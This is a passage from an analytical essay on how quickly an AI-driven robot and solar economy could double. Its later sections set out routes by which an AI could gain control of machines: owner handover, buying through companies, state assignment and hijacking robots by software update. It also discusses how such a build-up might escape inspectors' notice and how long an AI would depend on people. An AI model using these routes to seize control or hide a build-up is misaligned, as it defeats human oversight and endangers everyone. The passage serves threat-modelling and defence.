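| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

In the solar economy, electricity is by far the slowest industry. Its payback time alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the other industries lower this to 0.48, which gives a doubling time of 17 months. Binder has also estimated, more cautiously, that electrifying at today's costs would give a doubling time closer to two years than one.

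Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but not for long. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover another 1,500 billion. Roughly 500 billion of the barrels used so far went into building the machines, buildings and roads that exist now. Doubling that stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel the economy would burn in the meantime. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, far more than remains. Natural gas would become a serious constraint once the economy reached eight to ten times its current size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. When a reader objected that companies already make oil from coal and gas, Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said the oil limit applies only to today's production methods.

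### A power system built to last a year

To see how much better solar power could get, Binder and Claude designed a system that uses as little energy as possible to build. Like other machines suited to a fast-growing economy, it is short-lived. Each part needs to last only one year, instead of the 25 years typical of solar installations.

Most of the saving comes from using less material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows for turning ore into metal, but solar panels can be made much thinner than today's. Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystalline materials that capture sunlight in a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

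At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panel converts 25% of it and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts

Making a square metre of panel takes 4.08 MJ. At 40 watts, the panel repays this in 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

A complete system also needs cables, converters and batteries. Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron as they charge. The iron rusts as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion, but their main ingredient costs almost nothing. The last column below assumes factories could make every material with the minimum energy thermodynamics allows.

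| Distance from panels to users | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

For a 1,000 km line, cables, towers and converters account for more than 60% of the energy needed to build the system with storage. Batteries save energy over long distances because they let the line carry a steady current. A line without them has to be thick enough for the midday peak and needs about two and a half times as much metal.

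### Adding the factories

The ten-day payback leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and trucks that make the system. As with the cost of robot factories, that energy matters more the faster the economy grows, because at a growth rate *g* the average machine is 1/*g* old.

Binder compared the energy that goes into building each plant with the energy in what it makes. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build, and the metal it produces in a year contains about 62 million MJ, so the cell breaks even after 16 days. For the 1,000 km system with storage, adding up all 36 processes gives a total payback time in days of

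*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*

where *g* is the growth rate per day. Since *g* can be at most 1/*T*, the two equations give a growth rate of 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. If the factories cost nothing, it would be about 7 days.

Processing materials and building the plants also take time. Binder assumes that most plants take two to three weeks to build, and up to five weeks if they have to heat up slowly. These delays raise the doubling time to 16 days, with a range of 9 to 23 days across the four designs Binder analysed. Even if materials spent up to twelve days in transit between steps, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

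Nobody has built an aluminium smelter in five weeks. But the estimated doubling time depends less on construction time than it seems to, because the plants contain little energy compared with what passes through them. If every plant took six months to build, Binder's equation would give a doubling time of about 33 days. If factories needed as much capital as today's but there were no delays, it would give 32 days.

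The parts are a bigger uncertainty. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and the design needs thin-film panels that survive a year outdoors. The battery needs a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. If that catalyst failed, a simpler one would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%. Claude also estimated the size and construction time of the plants, which exist only as lists of materials. Physics appears to allow a power supply that doubles in weeks, but nobody has demonstrated one.

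The calculation ignores almost everything except energy, so it sets only a lower limit on the doubling time, and a whole economy could take much longer than weeks to double. With today's methods for everything else, machine tools and steel would keep the doubling time at about five and a half months even if energy were free.

Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is much less sure about vehicles, robots and chips. An economy doubling every 16 days would grow about 50-fold in the 90 days it takes to make a wafer of advanced chips.

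### Ore, land and heat

The solar power system needs some rare elements. Dividing the known reserves of each element by the amount in Binder's design gives the scale at which that element would run out. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power.

| Element | Power supply at which known reserves run out | Multiple of today's world power use |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 TW | 3 |
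| Iodine | 70 TW | 4 |
| Tin | 480 TW | 27 |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 30 |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 60 |
| Iron | 3,200 TW | 180 |

Caesium and iodine would therefore run short within two doublings of today's power supply. Binder expects that factories could switch to perovskites without caesium and extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. The table also covers building the system only once, but the parts last a year, so the economy would have to recycle them or mine new material every year.

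The copper resources geologists have identified would run out at between 1,700 and 2,400 TW, when solar panels covered roughly 30–40% of the world's land. Binder says copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land, but that seems to count copper that nobody has found yet. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, since an aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger, however.

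For the wider economy, the main problem with minerals is declining ore quality. Halving the metal content of ore means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. According to *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, the copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and would fall to about 0.15% if the economy grew tenfold. Mining a tonne of copper would then take 3.3 times as much capital as it does today. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

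Higher metal costs would barely slow growth at first, because a fast-growing economy is built mostly of steel and iron ore is plentiful. Binder estimates that they would lower the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. But the estimate covers only the first few doublings, so it is little guide to what would happen after ten. Some metals could become expensive much sooner. A reader calculated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate of output would cost more than the entire economy produces.

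Very short doubling times could last only briefly on Earth. Solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 8.4 doublings above today's power use. At 16 days per doubling, growth would reach that limit in four and a half months.

Waste heat could also set a limit. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes the Earth's ability to release it as the hardest physical limit to engineer around. Solar power largely avoids the problem, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but fusion or nuclear power on that scale would not.

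None of these limits would stop an AI from building billions of robots. If a humanoid drew 1 kilowatt, ten billion would use 10 terawatts, a little over half of the power the world uses today. Building the robots and the industry behind them would take more power.

### What living things show

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could ever multiply by looking at how fast animals and plants reproduce. They chose animals with brains because these can respond to their surroundings, as a useful machine would have to. A fruit fly takes a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If all of them survived, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable guess at the shortest possible doubling time.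 Shulman used a similar comparison to argue that doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate.

Davidson and Hadshar also extended learning curves until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. With their middle assumption, the doubling time fell to a few hours. That is too short for almost any solar-powered economy, because each of Binder's panels takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it. Even if making a panel took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the panel would need almost nine hours to generate it, and that leaves no energy for robots or factories.

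In the online discussion of *The industrial explosion*, one reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the shortest possible doubling time, just as it had no reason to make the cheetah as fast as physically possible. On this view, a superintelligence should be able to do better, so biology would show an achievable doubling time rather than the shortest possible one.

Another reader thought the comparison misleading in the opposite direction. Animals eat food that already contains most of the complex molecules they need, like a factory that finds finished components lying on the ground. The reader estimated that an animal's raw materials require about 1 MJ per kilogram, while industrial machinery requires about 100 MJ. Someone replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, makes its own food and still doubles in days. The reader answered that duckweed takes its ingredients from air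 and water, whereas industry has to extract its materials from rock.

Living things prove that physics allows complicated, self-copying objects to double in days. But no organism smelts metal or makes a motor, so machines made of steel and silicon might double more slowly or more quickly. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure. One commenter proposed getting around this by breeding tiny creatures and merging them into large biological robots through something like metamorphosis, but nobody has shown how to do this.

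Size also matters. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species with nine artificial systems, some real and some only proposed. Their trend line is

replication time in seconds = 17.8 million × *M*^(1/4)

where *M* is mass in kilograms. A replicator with a ten-thousandth of the mass would copy itself ten times as fast. An 80-kilogram machine would take about 1.7 years. The line is only a loose guide, since it gives ten years for NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory, which the designers expected to copy itself in one. Freitas and Merkle treat organisms as a benchmark for the least that future machines should achieve, and expect self-copying machines a metre or more across to take months or years without nanotechnology.

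### A smaller machine shop

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposed a design that would be much faster than this trend. The machine is a metal shed, one metre on each side and weighing 50 kilograms, with a 30-centimetre robot inside. The robot uses a lathe, a milling machine and other tools, all a fifth of their normal size. An AI in a distant data centre controls the robot.

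Carl Feynman estimated that a machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in an ordinary machine shop, and a professional machinist thought this reasonable. The smaller shop is five times as fast because its tools move at the same speed over a fifth of the distance. The robot works about four times as many hours as a person, but Feynman assumes that it takes twice as long over each job:

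1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year

or about five weeks. If the robot took three to ten times as long as a person, as today's robots typically do, the shop would need about 8 to 26 weeks.

Not all of a small shop's equipment scales down well. Ovens lose heat faster as they shrink, and electric motors have to be larger in proportion. A steel furnace also has a minimum size, which Feynman guesses is about a cubic metre of molten metal, enough for one mill to supply 15,000 sheds. Small machines also make small products, so Feynman proposes multiplying the small shops first and then having them build larger ones in stages. Under this plan, there would be a thousand sheds after one year and a billion after three, and the billion sheds would draw 3 TW of electricity.

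The sheds would still need outside supplies. By weight, the inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% other things, including all the electronics. A billion sheds would need about a million tonnes of these other parts. Critics argued that most of the difficulty lies in that 2%. Feynman agreed that these parts are worth far more per kilogram than steel and that the project would take many years.

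Experience in ordinary factories supports the critics. One reader had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its machines could often run unattended for six hours or more, but they still needed people. Nobody has built Feynman's shed, so the five-week doubling time is an engineer's untested estimate. It is still more relevant to robots than Binder's energy calculation, because it covers making machine parts.

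### Molecular manufacturing

Shrinking machines as far as possible leads to *molecular manufacturing*, in which tiny machines would build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea to a 1959 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman, who saw no physical law against moving matter atom by atom.

Freitas and Merkle suggest that molecular assemblers might copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, would take less than six hours, although they give a figure of two and a half days. Their design for an assembler was still theoretical when they wrote.

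Even machines built with perfect control of atoms would need energy. If they doubled every 1,000 seconds, they could not run on newly built solar panels and would need fuel or an existing power supply. A large mass of them would also have to get rid of its heat. Binder expects a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country to take weeks to double, like the minimal solar system. If it could do everything locally, its energy supply might double in several days.

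## How an AI could come to control the machines

An AI would not automatically control the robots that factories build, even if they built a billion a year. Every robot has an owner, who chooses its software, pays for its electricity and can usually switch it off. The roughly 5 million industrial robots now in factories belong to many companies. To gain control of them, an AI would need willing owners, money to buy machines, a government that put it in charge, or a way to take control without permission.

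### Four routes to control

Owners may hand over control because the AI runs their business better than people do. In an early experiment, the company Andon Labs lets AI agents run small businesses. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic’s office, and within a year its agents were running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks AI could run a company like Walmart in about two years.

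The results so far are much less impressive than that forecast. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. In September the San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Better models may avoid such mistakes, but a factory owner would want to see that before giving an AI control.

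Once AI is good enough, competition could push companies to adopt it quickly. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, argues that AI companies and chipmakers would automate their own operations within a couple of years of AI being able to do the work. Owners could take back control if somebody knew how to run the business without the AI. But Petersson expects future chief operating officers to have few colleagues, so few people would be able to take over.

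An AI could also buy or commission machines through a company. It would need people to act for it legally, as Andon Labs does by formally employing the shop's staff. Money would be a small obstacle at first. IDC estimates that the humanoids shipped in 2025 brought in $440 million, so one large company could have bought the whole year's output. At $30,000 each, $1 trillion would buy 33 million humanoids, far more than factories can now build.

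Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more ambitious version, in which one company comes to own more physical capital than everyone else combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, after nine months it would have

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

With yearly doubling, the company would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world did not grow. It would probably lose its lead in AI long before then, and its government would have strong security reasons to intervene. An AI that wanted only a few million robots would need far less capital, so this calculation does not rule out the company route.

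A state could build the fleet itself and put an AI in charge of it. Governments can commandeer factories and pay for machines that make no profit. They also have a motive, since an automated economy could produce weapons without defence workers, and Binder expects states to need ever fewer soldiers to use those weapons. The AI's control would then depend on whether officials could still overrule it. Binder warns that governments which no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to their citizens. They would also rely on fewer people who could refuse an order from an official or an AI.

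The remaining route is to take control of machines already in use. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. How much the AI gained would depend on how well makers had secured the robots, what the robots could do, and how quickly their owners could shut them down. The paper recommends specialized robots with no more strength, movement or computing power than their jobs require. It also suggests a secure channel through which authorized people could always intervene. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance across millions of machines.

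Few of today's machines would help an AI build more machines. The most useful are the robot arms and machine tools in working factories, because people have already set them up for production. Self-driving vehicles and warehouse carts could carry materials between them, and drones could inspect sites. An AI that took over every robot in the world would still need people to load trucks, clear jams and replace broken parts.

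### Working through people first

An AI could start acting in the physical world without robot bodies by paying or persuading people to act for it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources than they do. Planned Obsolescence adds that AI systems might firmly control the world while still relying on people for essential physical work.

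People directed by AI could also do much of the early building. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such direction could raise physical output about tenfold, in three ways:

- *Better workers (2 times).* Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would advise them as they worked. Studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
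- *Better-run organizations (3 times).* The AI would plan production and coordinate people across sites. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- *More manual workers (2 times).* People whose office jobs AI had taken over would move into physical work.

These factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. Each factor is open to dispute, and the table shows how changing one affects the result.

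| Assumption | Workers | Organizations | Number of workers | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 times |
| Nobody moves into manual work | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 times |
| Organizations improve by only 12%, Binder's figure for manufacturing | 2 | 1.12 | 2 | 4.5 times |
| AI makes the average worker five times as productive | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 times |

The last row reflects an objection from the online discussion of *The industrial explosion*. A critic argued that the estimate assumes a normal distribution of worker quality, in which very few people are far from average. If the best workers are many times better than the rest, AI direction could achieve much more. Todd replied that most studies do find roughly normal distributions, except in elite knowledge work, but agreed that the studies may miss some effects, such as a worker's influence on team morale. The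 objection is weaker for factory work, where the speed of the line limits what even an excellent worker can produce.

Another reader doubted that the manual workforce could double, since manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers might prefer to live on benefits. Equipment also limits output. Power stations already run for most of the week, so running them longer could raise their output by only about a fifth. A tenfold rise would require many new plants, which would take time to build even with perfect instructions.

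People also might not accept such close direction. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, but doubts that they would "put up with that".

The San Francisco shop offers a little evidence about whether people would work for an AI. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the shop's AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the attendance policy it had written. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Other workers called working for an AI nauseating, according to the Israeli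 news site ynet. But they had taken the job, and the company guaranteed their pay. Many people already follow instructions from software at work, so wages may matter more than distaste. Workers could still quit or strike, unlike robots under an AI's control.

### What a head start is worth

If two countries start from the same size and grow at the same rate, the one that starts earlier leads by a factor of

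2^(head start / doubling time)

With yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the output. With a doubling time of four years, it means only 1.4 times.

| Doubling time of the automated economy | Six-month head start | One-year head start | Two-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
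| 4 years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

A real leader might start from a smaller base. China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025. If their starting points differed by the same ratio, the United States would need a head start of 3.2 years to match China with a doubling time of one year, and almost 13 years with a doubling time of four.

The later starter might also grow faster. If the leader begins two years earlier but doubles every two years, while its rival doubles every year, the rival catches up two years after it starts.

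Countries that can build quickly may gain more than those that lead in AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if better software were enough to drive AI progress, the United States would benefit most, because it has most of the computing power. If progress also required new factories, mines and power stations, China and the Gulf states would be in a stronger position, because they can expand industry quickly and regulate it lightly. Authoritarian governments might also be able to make their economies save and reinvest more. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, and one that reinvests everything doubles about once a year. After five years, the first would be 8 times its original size and the second about 32 times.

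Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still achieve industrial dominance, and that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure presumably comes from how long economies have recently taken to double. It seems too high, because a country with twice as many factories of the same kind can make more weapons but not necessarily better ones.

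A country that leads in AI may also struggle to keep that advantage to itself. Forethought points out that most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad, so an American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots that would be in Germany. The country with the robots and the country whose company ran the AI would then each have some power over the fleet.

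A reader in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought secrets would leak much less once AIs did all the sensitive research. In that case, even a small nation with a head start of years could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That condition is hard to meet because a small nation would depend on imported machine tools and chips for the first few doublings.

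### How visible a build-up would be

A small fleet could go unnoticed. At the factory density that Denain and Rivière assume, a plant building 10,000 humanoids a year would need about 110,000 square feet, the size of an ordinary warehouse. Building ten million a year would take a thousand times as much space and 20 times the world's current output of planetary reducers. Parts makers would see the orders for those reducers long before the robots appeared. The bidding war for machinery and construction workers that Binder expects would also be hard to miss.

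Rising electricity use would be a late sign of a robot buildup. Ten million humanoids drawing a kilowatt each would use only about 0.3% of the world's electricity. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output takes about four years to double, and by then tens of millions of robots exist.

Inspectors could learn from orders and building sites only that somebody was building robots. During a boom, hundreds of companies might be doing so for ordinary commercial reasons, and a company that an AI was acting through would look much like its competitors. If owners handed existing machines to an AI, or an AI took them over, there might be no unusual construction. Inspectors would also need to know which software ran the machines and who could overrule it.

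One way to compare reaction times is to assume people notice a build-up at 1% of some dangerous size. The remaining hundredfold growth takes 6.6 doublings, whatever that size is.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Time from 1% to full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth of industrial robots | Operational stock | 8 years | 53 years |
| Robots building robots | Whole automated economy | 1 year | 6.6 years |
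| New factories after a demand shock | Annual production of humanoids | 6–8 months | 3.3–4.4 years |
| Better use of known methods | Whole automated economy | 4–8 months | 2.2–4.4 years |
| A company outgrowing the world | The company's capital | 1 month | 7 months |
| Minimal solar power system | Power supply | 16 days | 3.5 months |

The last two rows are much more speculative than the others. The monthly doubling is the rate the company would need, and the 16-day figure covers little besides energy. The humanoid row extends a growth rate that Denain and Rivière estimate for only about three years, so parts shortages could make the actual time longer.

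A government that took two years to respond would face an economy four times as large if it doubled every year, and 8 to 64 times as large if it doubled every four to eight months. Waiting for clear proof would therefore put the government at a serious disadvantage in the faster cases.

Converting existing factories would give less warning. Rodriguez, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, writes that superintelligent systems would create a robot economy within months. Kokotajlo, replying to Todd, says the first refit would take about six months. People would almost certainly notice car plants switching to making robots, but they would have only those months to decide what to do, and they might welcome the change.

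Some signs could appear earlier. Cotra and Lee would watch the number, cost and durability of humanoids, and Cotra would also track how many people it still takes to produce AI. A fall in that number would show that AI was becoming less dependent on people, even if the number of robots looked unremarkable.

### Repair, power and spare parts

A fleet of robots would still depend on people for a long time. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that AI runs on electricity from power stations that people operate, so an AI that got rid of everyone today would probably doom itself. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND writes that a hostile AI would need to control key physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing for long enough, and be able to carry on without people.

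The robots would soon need charging and replacement parts. A humanoid would stop within hours without recharging. If dexterous hands lasted two months on average and failed at random, only about 5% would still work six months after deliveries of new ones stopped. Simple grippers would last longer, but robots using them could do fewer repairs.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Lee expects the number to fall slowly because the last human tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be there. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten, and Lee thinks that if every chip worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because they are valuable, and that more capable AI could learn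 the rest by trial and error.

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI could maintain and expand its own industry without people. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. Lee is cautious partly because sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still have not. Even if the robot fleet doubled every year, AI might still need people, because a very large fleet can lack a few essential skills.

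Cotra argues that the risk would rise well before an AI could do without people entirely. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to keep much of society functioning and cooperative, while one that needed only a few thousand could rely on people it had coerced or who had chosen its side. Meanwhile, people would depend more on the machines. If robots grew the food and maintained the power grid, switching them off could do serious harm, so people might hesitate to do so even while they still could.
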